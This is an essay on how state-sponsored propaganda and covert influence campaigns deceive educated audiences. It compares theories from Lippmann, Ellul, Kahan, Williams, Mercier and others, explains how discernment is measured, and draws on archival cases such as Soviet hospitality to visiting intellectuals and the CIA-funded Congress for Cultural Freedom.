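# Propaganda and the educated audience: how state-sponsored influence deceives people and which habits of mind protect against it

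## What propaganda is and what it means to be fooled

Propaganda is organised communication meant to influence an audience for its sponsor's ends, whether its content is true or false. Governments direct it at their own citizens and at those of other countries, and they often hide their part in it. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, worked to rally the public behind the First World War. Between the world wars, he and several of his contemporaries assumed that the media had a direct and powerful influence on people. Later scholars abandoned that view. *From Panic to Policy*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review* that traces this history, finds no consensus today on how well foreign propaganda works.

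Well-informed people often assume that propaganda does not concern them. In *Information and Propaganda*, an essay from the 1950s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul mocked the citizen who takes information to be honest and propaganda to be lies, keeps up with the news, and feels safe. Ellul thought such people were guarding against the wrong thing, because propagandists had learned long before that "truth pays". Researchers can test whether educated people are easier or harder to deceive than others, but their answers depend a good deal on what they count as propaganda, education and deception.

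### True propaganda, false claims and hidden sponsors

In everyday speech the word propaganda implies lying, but American law used it more widely. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who act for foreign governments to register, and for decades they also had to put the sponsor's name on anything that met the Act's definition of "political propaganda". In 1983 the Department of Justice applied that term to three films from the National Film Board of Canada about nuclear war and acid rain, one of which had won an Academy Award. Barry Keene, a California state senator who wanted to show the films, challenged the term in court. He presented a poll suggesting that 49.1 per cent of the public would be less inclined to vote for a candidate who had shown such films, but he lost in the U.S. Supreme Court. The majority opinion in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) distinguishes the popular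 meaning of propaganda, which is slanted, misleading speech, from the Act's meaning, which also included "completely accurate" material. The Department applied the term to material from allies as well as adversaries.

The wide sense is more useful for studying deception. Several philosophers have preferred to build a defect into the definition. Randal Marlin, for instance, describes propaganda as communication that gets round people's rational judgement. Hyska (2021), in *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, offers a counterexample. Employees are trying to form a union, and management hands out pamphlets about similar workplaces where a union drive led the company to outsource the work and the organisers lost their jobs. Every story is true, and the inference that organising is risky may be sound, but most people would still call the pamphlets propaganda. The narrow definition also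 partly prejudges whether propaganda can move careful reasoners, because if it works through bad reasoning by definition, then anyone it moves has reasoned badly.

Propaganda can succeed even when it fools nobody. Hyska borrows the idea of "hard propaganda" from the political scientist Haifeng Huang, who uses it for messages so crude that citizens see through them. Many Chinese viewers ridicule the state's flagship evening news, but its presence on their screens every night is good evidence that the state is strong. Huang found that Chinese students who knew the government's messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more convinced of its power to keep order and less willing to express dissent.

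An influence campaign is a coordinated effort by a state or its agents to change what a foreign or domestic public believes, feels or does. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a campaign in which Russian operatives ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Its operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

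Those forgeries are disinformation in the vocabulary that Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan proposed in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe. First Draft's *One year on, we’re still not recognizing the complexity of information disorder* summarises disinformation as false information that someone knowingly shares to cause harm, and misinformation as false information that someone shares without meaning harm. Wardle and Derakhshan also use a third term, malinformation, for genuine material that someone shares to cause harm, such as private letters. A forged leak is disinformation when the operative who made it spreads it, but misinformation when a reader forwards it because she believes it. Psychologists tend to ignore the sharer's motive. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses "misinformation" for false information in general, as do many of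 the experiments on the subject.

Covert sponsorship is paying for or directing a message while hiding the sponsor from the audience, and sometimes from the speaker. The message itself can be true. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese in origin, whose users generated social media comments and images claiming that new data centres were raising electricity prices for average American families. The company called this an attempt to manipulate "a legitimate debate". According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026), the campaign's facts were true. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it also had an interest in how people viewed those complaints, but unlike the Chinese interest, it was visible to readers.

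### Being wrong about the claim, the speaker or the proportions

The data centre comments and the forged leaks deceive people about different things. A reader fooled by a forged document is wrong about a claim, which is the kind of error that fact-checkers look for and most laboratory studies measure.

A reader who takes a paid comment for a neighbour's complaint is wrong about who is speaking, even if everything in the comment is true. She misjudges how disinterested the speaker is and, if there are many such comments, how many ordinary people share the worry. Justice Hugo Black, in a 1943 dissent that the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in Keene's case, wrote that the registration law was meant to keep readers from being "deceived by the belief that the information comes from a disinterested source". A sponsor's identity is evidence about what a message may leave out, even though having a sponsor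 doesn't make a true statement false. The Court accepted the latter point to the extent that Canada's interest in acid rain did not necessarily undermine its films. The communication scholar J. Michael Sproule has argued that people listen differently when they know that someone is trying to win them over. Hiding the sponsor takes away their reason to ask what the message leaves out.

A person can also be wrong about what matters, when each statement is true but the selection or emphasis misleads. One of Hyska's examples is a speaker who answers a question about police violence with the statistic that other Black people commit 93 per cent of the killings of Black Americans. A listener could conclude that Black communities are unusual, because the speaker leaves out that most crime of every kind happens within communities. Quaranto and Stanley's *Propaganda* gives a more elaborate example,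 Frederick Hoffman's 1896 book of racial statistics. Hoffman attributed the social problems of poor white immigrants to their surroundings but refused to explain those of Black Americans the same way. The book is full of evidence, and a reader who checked each table could miss that Hoffman had ruled out a possible explanation before he began.

This last error is the hardest to identify, because honest people also select what to report. Ellul points out that infant mortality in North Africa fell rapidly between 1918 and 1936 and that hardly anyone reported it, while newspapers gave ample space to accidents and murders. No sponsor was responsible. He also doubts that a source's intentions can be used to separate information from propaganda, since nobody can see what another person intends. His doubt is reasonable for a newspaper or a ministry's press office, but less so for covert state campaigns,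 whose organisers leave evidence of their intentions in contracts, instructions and progress reports. Selection deceives when the choice serves a sponsor's ends and the audience takes the result for a fair sample.

### The audience and the commentator

The people who produce propaganda are sometimes deceived too. According to OpenAI, the people whom the Social Research Center recruited in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for a Russian operation. They did their research in good faith, and much of what the center published was their own original work. Researchers, journalists and online commentators in this position can be right about every claim they make and still be wrong about who employs them and why that employer chose them. The commentators at Tenet Media, an American outlet that US prosecutors linked in 2024 to secret Russian money, also said they had not known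 about the Russian involvement.

A commentator who has been fooled can pass his error on to his audience. Listeners decide how far to trust a message partly from source cues, meaning signs of who is speaking. Sincerity is a strong cue, and a commentator who believes what he says doesn't have to fake it. Source cues can fool editors too. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers an Iranian operation, labelled "Bogus Bylines", in which seven invented journalists pitched articles on the US–Iran conflict. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of them, and one of those outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The same operators also wrote social media comments in bulk, which attracted few likes, views or replies. These figures don't measure whether anybody changed their mind about Iran, but the operators had much more success fooling a few editors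 than addressing the public directly.

### What "sophisticated" can mean

Editors and researchers are presumably sophisticated people, but "sophisticated" covers several qualities that psychologists and political scientists measure separately. Education is the simplest, and survey researchers ask for the highest qualification a person holds. For political knowledge, researchers give a short factual quiz on office-holders, institutions and current policy. Numeracy tests consist of small problems with percentages, risks and probabilities. Analytical thinking is the tendency to check a first answer, and researchers usually measure it with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. A question in the same style is "A cup and saucer cost 12 euros together, and the cup costs 10 euros more than the saucer. What does the saucer cost?" The correct answer is one euro,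 though two comes to mind first.

People who do well on one of these measures often do well on the others, but a person can have one quality without the others. *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news* (Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier work, some of which links education to better detection of misinformation and some to overconfidence. It is also unclear which kind of deception each quality should help people detect. Political knowledge should help a reader recognize a false claim about a parliament, but it is harder to see how skill at arithmetic would help them find out who paid for an article.

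### Discernment and response bias

Suppose a reader sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true and four of the false. She then reads a warning about fake news, judges twenty similar headlines, and believes six of the true and two of the false. An organisation that counted only the false headlines she believed would report a success, because that number fell by half, but she also believed fewer of the true ones.

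The warning did not change her discernment, which is how well a person tells true items from false ones. The gap between the share of true headlines she accepted and the share of false ones was 0.4 both before the warning (0.8 minus 0.4) and after it (0.6 minus 0.2), and she judged 14 of the 20 correctly each time. She became more reluctant to call anything true, which is a shift in response bias, a general leaning towards calling items true or towards calling them false, regardless of their content.

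Researchers often calculate discernment and response bias with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's skill from the judge's leanings. The hit rate H is the share of true items a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of false items the person accepts. The function z converts each rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. Discernment is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Response bias is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative for people who accept items readily and positive for people who are strict.

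| | True accepted | False accepted | Gap | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| After the warning | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.4 | 1.1 | +0.29 |
| A real gain, for comparison | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0 |

The gap and d′ agree here because the two sets of answers mirror each other, but they can diverge. If she had dropped to five and one, the gap would still be 0.4 but d′ would have risen to about 1.3. Two research teams using different measures could therefore describe the same reader differently.

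Strictness also makes people reject true claims, and how many they reject depends on what they read. Most of the information people meet is true, as Hubeny and colleagues note. If 90 of every 100 headlines in this reader's feed are true, the warning makes her stop believing two false headlines and eighteen true ones.

Hubeny and colleagues add myside bias, the habit of accepting what suits one's own views and dismissing what does not. They define it as the difference between a person's response biases for these two kinds of claim. The first two rows of the table would show myside bias if they came from one partisan who accepted eight true and four false headlines favouring her party, but six true and two false headlines favouring the other. Training in how to spot falsehoods may do little for someone whose trouble is a lenient standard for her own side.

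Partisanship can also distort the measurement. Dobbs and colleagues showed 500 Americans 70 true and 70 false headlines. Of the false ones, 54 favoured Republicans and 16 favoured Democrats; of the true ones, 31 favoured Republicans and 39 favoured Democrats. A Democrat who accepted every headline that suited her party, true or not, would accept 56 per cent of the true items and 23 per cent of the false, and would seem discerning. A Republican who did the same would accept 44 per cent of the true items and 77 per cent of the false, and would seem worse than chance. To correct for this, the researchers repeated their analyses on a balanced set of 64 headlines. Studies that skip this step can mistake party loyalty for skill at telling true headlines from false ones. Even a balanced set tests only whether people judge claims correctly. It would not detect that a reader who correctly accepts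 a true statement about electricity prices has no idea who planted it.

### Intellectual humility and what resembles it

Intellectual humility, which some writers call epistemic humility, means recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and one's evidence limited. It differs from low confidence, because a humble person can be quite certain of things she has good evidence for. Dobbs and colleagues asked people how sure they were after each headline, on a scale from one to four, and then calculated how well confidence separated each person's right answers from the wrong ones. A score of 1 on their measure means that confidence tracks correctness as well as the person's discernment allows. Answering "not confident" every time would not help someone, because she would doubt her right and wrong answers equally.

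Deference differs in that a person leaves the judgement to somebody else. Relying on experts is often sensible for someone who knows the limits of her own evidence, but she still has to decide who counts as an expert. Propagandists use a name like Social Research Center so that she will accept a group as expert without making that decision herself.

Cynicism is perhaps the most likely to be mistaken for humility, because the cynic also refuses to be taken in. In the terms of the table, he has a very high c, so he accepts few falsehoods and few truths. But he is often very sure that everyone lies, and doesn't admit that he may be wrong. Some sponsors want their audiences to be cynical. Quaranto and Stanley point to RT, the Russian state broadcaster, whose motto is "Question More", and argue that instilling doubt is easier than instilling belief, because it does not require convincing anyone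 of a claim that others could refute.

Actively open-minded thinking is the quality closest to humility. It means looking for evidence against one's own view and revising the view when the evidence calls for it, so it involves acting on doubts as well as having them. Researchers usually measure both qualities with questionnaires, but the least humble people may be the worst judges of their own humility. Hubeny and colleagues expected people high in either quality to show less myside bias, but their data did not clearly support this.

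The evidence on propaganda comes from very different kinds of sources. Archives and court files can show what sponsors wanted, whom they paid and what they hid, but seldom whether anyone's opinion changed. Field data record who saw a message, though many of those people may have agreed with it already. Experiments can isolate a cause because the researcher decides who sees what, but they usually last a few minutes and take place in an artificial setting. Surveys show which traits go with which beliefs, but not which came first. Training trials test whether people can learn to resist deception, and they are most informative when researchers follow up weeks later and measure discernment along with suspicion.

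## Theories of why clever people might be easy or hard to fool

### Simplified pictures and the feeling of understanding

Most of what anyone believes about public affairs comes from other people's reports, and intelligence doesn't change that. Lippmann's *Public Opinion* (1922) describes an island where English, French and German residents lived together in 1914. The mail steamer came once in sixty days, so they went on as friends for six weeks after their countries went to war. Lippmann thought everybody was in the islanders' position much of the time. The world is too big and changes too fast for people to know it directly, so they act on a simplified picture of it, which he called a pseudo-environment. Their actions have consequences in the real environment.

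People fill in the picture with stereotypes, the ready-made types their culture gives them. They notice one trait, say that a man is an agitator or went to Harvard, and supply the rest from memory. Lippmann didn't think anybody could give this up, because looking at everything afresh is exhausting. He also thought stereotypes protect people's sense of their place in society, so a challenge to them feels like an attack on the order of things.

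A propagandist who controls the reports can shape how people see events. During the battle of Verdun in 1916, French communiqués emphasized German deaths and omitted French ones. A staff officer had invented a way of calculating German losses that added about a hundred thousand every two weeks. The communiqués left readers to conclude for themselves that France was winning the war of attrition. Jean de Pierrefeu, who edited them, wrote that the French command came to believe it too.

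Training did not protect people in Lippmann's examples either. One involved several US senators who, he pointed out, were trained lawyers and knew the rules of evidence. In September 1919 they read in the *Washington Post* that American marines had landed on the Dalmatian coast under British orders. One senator demanded an investigation. Soon Republicans were attacking the landing and the Democratic leader was defending it, while the Senate was still debating whether to find out if the story was true. A few days later an official report showed that the marines had landed at the request of the Italian government.

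Lippmann also cited an experiment at a psychology congress in Göttingen, where two men burst into the hall and staged a fight that lasted about twenty seconds. Forty people there wrote reports. Only one got fewer than 20 per cent of the main facts wrong, and thirteen got more than half wrong. He concluded that they had seen their stereotype of a brawl. The figures show that trained observers make mistakes, but to blame stereotypes he also needed to show that the mistakes made the scene more like a typical brawl.

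Readers in a free country can compare one report with another, which gives them some protection against propaganda. Lippmann partly agreed, since even in wartime the enemy's communiqués got through and soldiers on leave talked. But he thought official secrecy, distance and lack of time also keep people from events, and that these matter more than military censorship because the public knows about the censor and makes allowances. His argument applies well to covert sponsorship, since readers can't make allowances for a contract they haven't heard of.

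If Lippmann is right, people who depend on the same filtered reports should make the same mistakes, however much they differ in intelligence. Evidence that clever readers regularly work out what the censor removed, without another source, would count against him. He made an exception for education that makes people aware of their preconceptions and where they came from.

Lippmann explains why people need simple pictures, but says less about why they stop looking once they have one. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, offers an explanation in *The seductions of clarity*. Nobody has enough attention to pursue every question to the end, so people need a quick sign that they have thought enough. They keep going when they feel confused and move on when a matter feels clear. But a matter can feel clear to someone who doesn't understand it, so a manipulator who can produce that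 feeling can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

Someone who understands a subject can sort new cases, see how they connect, and explain them to others. The manipulator imitates this by offering a system that makes all of it easy, and he has an advantage over honest teachers because his system doesn't have to be accurate. One of Nguyen's examples is the world view of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, as the communication scholars Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella described it. Limbaugh divided the world into two sides at war and told his listeners that the liberal media would accuse him of lying. When the accusations came, they confirmed his prediction, and listeners had the satisfaction of being able to explain them.

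Nguyen's other main example is a university where he once worked, which required departments to code students' test results under official learning outcomes. A database then used the results as evidence that the department, and finally the whole university, was living up to its "Core Values". Staff could see how everything connected and could easily justify what they did, which made it tempting not to ask whether the numbers were the right way to judge an education. Someone who is quick at using a system will get more of the feeling Nguyen describes, so skill could make the problem worse, though he doesn't claim that clever people are more at risk.

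The philosopher J. D. Trout thinks people should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by whether they predict correctly. Nguyen replies that this suits scientists, who can spend generations on a question, but not voters, who have to decide before an election. He adds that mistakes about morality or distant social problems can go unnoticed for years, whereas mistakes in bridge design are easy to notice because the bridge falls down.

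Nguyen's remedy is to grow suspicious of ideas that explain everything too easily. But true explanations can also be clear, so a reader who took this advice might reject more ideas without getting better at telling true ones from false ones. Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. If he is right, people who feel they understand something better, without having learned more about it, will look for less further evidence.

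### Why clever people might be easier targets

The limits that Lippmann and Nguyen describe apply to everyone. Ellul's *Propaganda*, published in English in 1965, went further and argued that education makes modern propaganda possible. People first have to be able to read, and Ellul cited German research from the 1930s which found that propaganda had no effect in remote areas where people could hardly read. People also need some knowledge of events, because a claim that the United States used germ warfare in Korea means nothing to someone who has never heard of the Korean War.

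The news comes in fragments, mostly about disasters, so the person who follows it ends up with a frightening and incoherent picture of the world. He then wants an explanation that puts the fragments in order, and propaganda offers one. Propagandists also encourage the educated man's belief that he is safe from them. Ellul wrote that French intellectuals went along with the germ warfare campaign more readily than anyone else.

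Konrad Kellen summarized Ellul's argument in his introduction to the English edition of *Propaganda*. He wrote that intellectuals are the most vulnerable to propaganda because they absorb the most second-hand information, feel obliged to have an opinion on every important question, and trust their own judgement. Ellul was less consistent. He thought most people feel the need to have opinions, and that the few who admit to pollsters that they have none are usually the best informed. He also called high intelligence, broad culture and constant critical practice the best weapons against propaganda. Ellul's argument best fits people who take in a lot of news without the time or habit of examining it, which describes many educated people but not all.

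Ellul offered little evidence for any of this. A reviewer in Times Higher Education called him an insightful thinker but also "a wild generaliser". Even if the germ warfare campaign did succeed first among intellectuals, that may be because they read more and so heard about it first, not because they were more gullible.

Ellul knew that experiments had found small effects, but he rejected their results. He said the researchers showed students a few pamphlets or films about a question that wasn't urgent to them, away from their normal surroundings. He also argued that even the control groups had lived amid propaganda all their lives, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. These are good reasons to doubt that a short experiment can measure the effect of years of propaganda. But they also weaken Ellul's own claim, because if nobody can measure the effect, he can't know that intellectuals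 feel it most.

One part of Ellul's theory can be tested. Among people who have come across a campaign equally often, those who follow the news more should accept more of it. If they accept the same amount or less, Ellul is wrong about how information affects people.

Ellul worried about people who read too much to examine any of it, while Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, worries about people who examine it closely in order to defend their own group's beliefs. His theory calls this identity-protective reasoning. One person's opinion about climate change or gun control has practically no effect on the climate or on crime, but it can greatly affect how her friends and colleagues treat her. She therefore has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right, and she may act on this incentive without noticing. If she is good with numbers, she is also better at finding flaws in evidence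 she dislikes. A sponsor who ties a claim to a group's identity can expect the group's most capable members to defend it without being paid.

Critics object that the same behaviour can come from honest reasoning. People in different parties start with different beliefs and trust different sources. A reader who doubts a study because it contradicts everything else she has read might be reasoning well, and a more skilled reader might do this more consistently. Kahan has tried to answer this objection with experiments that keep the evidence the same and change only which side it favours. That helps, but a surprising result is itself some reason to suspect a faulty method, so an honest reader could also treat the two versions differently. Kahan's theory predicts that the gap between parties should grow with numeracy or analytical thinking, but only on issues that have come to signal party membership.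 If skill brings partisans closer to the facts on those issues too, he is mistaken about what they use it for.

Kahan's reasoners make their own excuses, but people can also get them from others, as the philosopher Daniel Williams describes in *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022). Williams starts from the idea, recently revived by economists, that people can benefit from holding a belief whether or not it is true. It might comfort them, for example, or please their friends. But people can't believe whatever they like, because they need what looks to them like a good reason. When many people want to hold the same belief, others compete to supply the reasons and earn money and social rewards for it. Williams's main illustration is political media.

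A state with a hidden budget could easily enter such a market, because the customers are already looking for the reasons it would supply. Education could work either way. Educated customers might demand reasons that look better, with statistics and footnotes, and end up with the same conclusions as everybody else. Or they might be so good at making up their own reasons that they don't need anyone to supply them.

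It is hard to tell a reader who wants an excuse from one who honestly thinks her newspaper is the most accurate, since both would probably give the same answer if asked. But if the paper stays just as accurate and starts to publish evidence against their views, the reader who wants an excuse should go elsewhere and the other should stay.

Williams's theory is also better at explaining why people accept a message than why they believe a speaker's false identity. An essay in War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, interprets Ellul as saying that people choose their own disinformation, which is close to Williams's view. But a reader who wants arguments against a war has not chosen to get them from a foreign ministry using an invented name.

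In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, Williams discussed why good-faith attempts at rational persuasion are underrated, so he doesn't treat all argument as a search for excuses. He also discussed why the threat from disinformation might be overblown. That fits his theory well, since a campaign for a conclusion its audience doesn't want should persuade few people, however well made it is. If such campaigns regularly persuaded hostile audiences, that would be strong evidence against it.

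### Why people might be hard to fool

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber and colleagues argue on evolutionary grounds that humans must have mental abilities that guard against misinformation. People depend heavily on what others tell them, and others are sometimes mistaken or lying. If listening did people more harm than good, they would have stopped doing it, and then nobody would have had a reason to talk. To protect themselves, people can compare a message with what they already know and judge whether the speaker is competent and means well.

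Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has taken this further. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) opposes a tradition, running from ancient Greece through Marxism to some modern social psychology, which holds that ordinary people believe harmful messages because they defer too readily. Mercier argues that well-adapted creatures shouldn't be that gullible, and he later expanded the argument in the book *Not Born Yesterday*. A University of New England announcement of a talk on the same theme, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*, lists Nazi propaganda and American presidential campaigns among his examples of mass persuasion that failed. According to UnHerd, he found that Hitler's speeches did not win over most Germans.

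Mercier accepts that false beliefs spread, but he thinks credulity isn't the reason. People mostly take up a falsehood when it fits what they already believe or want to do, and they often do little about it. Even vocal believers in a flat earth keep the idea separate from the rest of their lives. Ellul would have said that such a belief isn't a success for propaganda. He thought propagandists mainly want action, and that once people have acted they must go on believing to justify themselves. So if Mercier is right, a campaign can win wide agreement and still achieve little.

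Mercier also argues that it takes mental effort to be open to other people's messages, and that people who can't make the effort fall back on what they already believed. A tired or distracted person should therefore be more stubborn than usual, contrary to the common idea that people are gullible when they don't think.

The *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* on the blog Traditions of Conflict agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation suggests, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The evolutionary argument leaves room for this doubt, because it shows only that listening to others benefits people on average, which is compatible with many harmful mistakes. We can also infer little from it about modern covert campaigns. People need to know something about a speaker to judge whether he means well, and the Iranian operators who invented seven journalists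 made sure that everything editors knew about these journalists was false.

Mercier could reply that people give little weight to what strangers say, and the same operators' social media comments did attract few responses. Ellul would have found such replies dangerous because he thought that people who believe propaganda is harmless won't bother to defend themselves against it. But that matters only if propaganda works, and Mercier's view on this can be tested. If he is right, campaigns should rarely get people to act against their existing beliefs and interests, so frequent conversions would refute him, though a few would not.

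In Mercier's theory, education matters fairly little, because everyone has these defences. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand think reasoning matters much more. They argue that people fall for false news mainly because they don't stop to think about it. A reader who relies on feeling may accept a false headline because it is familiar, even though she knows enough to reject it. Analytical thinkers should do better, even with headlines that flatter their own party. This view directly contradicts Kahan's, and Pennycook and Rand have run experiments to test it.

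However, careful thought is limited by what a person knows. A careful reader may notice that a headline is absurd, but not that someone secretly paid for a true one. If she has a false picture of a foreign country, careful thought may even lead her to reject a true report because it doesn't fit. Pennycook and Rand partly accept this, since they think people need relevant knowledge as well as reasoning. Their explanation is therefore strongest for false claims that readers know enough to catch, and it would be wrong if reflective people accepted as many of those claims as everyone else.

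### Where the theories conflict

The theories differ most over what reasoning does. Pennycook and Rand think it corrects errors that intuition lets through. Kahan and Williams think people often use it to protect beliefs they want to hold anyway. Sperber and Mercier take a middle position, arguing that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. That would make people lazy about their own arguments and fairly good at finding flaws in other people's, so a clever person who discusses the news with people who disagree should be much harder to fool than one who reads it alone.

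Theorists also disagree about how much to blame people who are fooled. The philosopher Quassim Cassam imagines Oliver, who believes that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, and attributes the belief to Oliver's gullibility and cynicism. Nguyen thinks this is too harsh, because people with limited time have to use shortcuts, and others design messages to exploit those shortcuts. In a later paper, Nguyen adds that people often condemn others for being vulnerable, although nobody could be invulnerable. Lippmann also put much of the blame on the reports people receive. If Nguyen and Lippmann are right, better habits offer only limited protection, and much depends on whether audiences can find out who is supplying the information. Pennycook and Rand's account gives more reason for hope about what individuals can do, since a person can learn to pause and think.

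Several observations could help decide between the theories. Some of the expectations in the table are implications that the writers did not state.

| Observation | One expectation | A rival expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinkers judge false headlines that suit their party | Pennycook and Rand: they accept fewer than other people do | Kahan: they accept as many or more |
| People judge messages while tired or distracted | Pennycook and Rand: they accept more falsehoods | Mercier: they cling to what they already believed |
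| Heavy and light followers of the news meet a campaign equally often | Ellul: the heavy followers accept more of it | Mercier: only the fit with their earlier beliefs matters |
| A campaign argues for something its audience dislikes | Lippmann: it can succeed if the audience has no other reports | Williams: it fails |
| An audience learns that a foreign state paid for a message it likes | Sperber and colleagues: it trusts the message less | Williams: it mostly keeps the message, because it still wants the reasons |
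| People read an explanation that feels clear but contains nothing new | Nguyen: they stop looking for evidence sooner | Williams: they stop only if they like the conclusion |

Much of the evidence about real campaigns doesn't distinguish between these theories. When someone shares a covert campaign's post that agrees with her politics, Kahan could say that she is defending her group, Williams that she has found the reasons she wanted, Mercier that nobody changed her mind, and Pennycook and Rand that she didn't stop to think. Cases are more useful when the message contradicted what its audience believed, or when the audience found out who was paying and had to decide whether to keep listening.

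## Archives: how intellectuals were courted in the twentieth century

Several governments worked hard in the twentieth century to win over foreign writers and scholars, and some of the government files are now open. Letters and memoirs also show what the intellectuals suspected at the time, or later said they had suspected.

### Guests of the Soviet Union

In 1925 the Soviet government set up VOKS, a society for cultural relations with foreign countries. VOKS sent publications abroad and arranged exhibitions, but its most important work was probably looking after visiting intellectuals. Carew explains in a review in the journal *The NEP Era* that the hosts chose prominent people who could influence others at home, which is why so many early guests were writers. Thousands of Europeans and Americans came in the 1920s and 1930s, according to the Wilson Center's summary of *Showcasing the Great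 Experiment*, a book by the historian Michael David-Fox.

In *Political Pilgrims*, the sociologist Paul Hollander described what he called the techniques of hospitality used on visiting intellectuals. The hosts first made a visitor feel comfortable and important, then showed him selected sights and people and kept him away from anyone likely to spoil the impression. Hollander thought the personal treatment may have mattered even more than the selected sights. He also mentions Jerzy Gliksman, a Polish lawyer who saw the Soviet Union first as a tourist and later as a prisoner in its labour camps.

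David-Fox worked from the hosts' own records, which show that they were not simply cynical. In 1928 the first head of VOKS, Olga Kameneva, said that left-wing European intellectuals were still more advanced than the young Soviet culture and that each side should learn from the other. *Origins of the Stalinist Superiority Complex* (David-Fox 2004) traces how this attitude gave way in the 1930s to an official claim that Soviet culture was superior in every respect. Officials also argued among themselves about "showcasing" and "Potemkin villages", according to a comment by the historian David Caute reprinted by the bookseller Powell's. They knew they were arranging what visitors saw, though some may have believed that the showpieces represented the country's future.

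Among the best-qualified guests were Sidney and Beatrice Webb, British social reformers who had helped found the London School of Economics and had spent decades studying trade unions and local government. They toured the Soviet Union in 1932 and three years later published *Soviet Communism: A New Civilisation?*, an admiring work of more than a thousand pages. Millions died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, but the Webbs denied there had been a general famine and put much of the blame for food shortages on peasants who resisted collective farming. In 1937, in the middle of Stalin's purges, they dropped the question mark from the title, and they never publicly withdrew the book.

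The Webbs' training probably made them easier to deceive. They were experts on constitutions, committees and official statistics, and the Soviet state could give them as many of these as they wanted. Malcolm Muggeridge, who was married to Beatrice's niece, went to Moscow as a newspaper correspondent in 1932, also hoping to admire what he found. Early in 1933 he travelled to the famine areas without permission and reported that people were starving. One family can't prove much, but Muggeridge was no better trained than the Webbs, and he learned of the starvation by going somewhere that nobody had prepared for him.

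Published praise doesn't always show what a visitor believed. According to *Showcasing the Great Experiment* (Howell, 2014), a review of David-Fox's book, the archives he used reveal what celebrity guests really thought of Stalinism. A writer with doubts might have kept quiet because he wanted another invitation or didn't want to help the Soviet Union's enemies, and so misled his readers without being fooled himself.

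Hollander looked for the cause in the visitors, asking why people who judged their own societies so harshly could admire Stalin's Soviet Union, and later Mao's China and Castro's Cuba. FitzLyon, in *Spectator Sport*, a review of Hollander's book, thought this seemed puzzling partly because people respect the visitors' intellects and so are reluctant to put their behaviour down to ordinary prejudice. He cited Bertrand Russell's remark that passions set people's aims and the intellect only finds the means. This is close to Kahan's theory, and the Webbs' thousand pages fit it well.

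### The Congress for Cultural Freedom

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) courted the same kind of people, but by funding their own projects. The Congress for Cultural Freedom grew out of a meeting of anti-communist intellectuals in Berlin in June 1950. It had an office in Paris and, by 1960, committees in 19 countries and six major journals. The CIA secretly paid for most of it until 1966. The best inside account is *Hearts and Minds* (Warner, 1999), a formerly secret history that the agency has released with passages removed.

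The Congress's best-known journal was *Encounter*, a London monthly that first appeared in 1953. The idea came from a 1951 meeting of senior CIA and British intelligence officers, according to *How the CIA plotted against us* (Saunders, 1999). They wanted a left-of-centre magazine to compete with the *New Statesman*, a weekly they thought too soft on communism. The CIA sent its money through a foundation. The British contributed less, partly in brown envelopes and partly in cheques signed by a film director and a millionaire who had agreed to act as fronts.

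The sponsors aimed at people who already disliked Soviet communism but would have distrusted an American government magazine. A CIA document for 1955 describes the purpose as countering Soviet influence among intellectuals and winning them as "a strategic asset". The project's officers relied on a few people who knew about the money, above all Michael Josselson, the CIA agent who ran the Paris office. Most of the others did not know, which according to the CIA history made them more effective because their support seemed "spontaneous and sincere". In 1957 the Congress helped send John Steinbeck, Ralph Ellison and other American writers to a conference in Tokyo, and it later took credit for reducing neutralism among Japanese intellectuals.

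Many of those who did not know about the CIA's funding had heard rumours. Irving Kristol, the first American co-editor of *Encounter*, dismissed them for reasons that seemed good to him. He thought that the CIA concentrated on espionage, and that the conservative secretary of state would hardly pay a group of social democrats. He had also met the trustees of the Farfield Foundation, the magazine's supposed benefactor. As he recalled in a 1967 letter that the CIA history quotes, its president had a yacht, all the trustees were plainly very rich, and the magazine lost only about $40,000 a year. These reasons were sensible, and some of them drew on a good knowledge of American politics. But Kristol was judging whether the story was plausible, and he reached the wrong answer because the CIA had chosen a plausible one.

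Others preferred not to find out. Walter Laqueur, who co-edited another of the Congress's journals, wrote that he did not know, "nor did I try very hard to find out". Norman Podhoretz, who hoped to succeed Kristol, thought the rumours were a romantic fantasy. He also saw no point in asking, since anyone who knew would have to deny it, and admitted that he might have taken the job even if he had known the truth.

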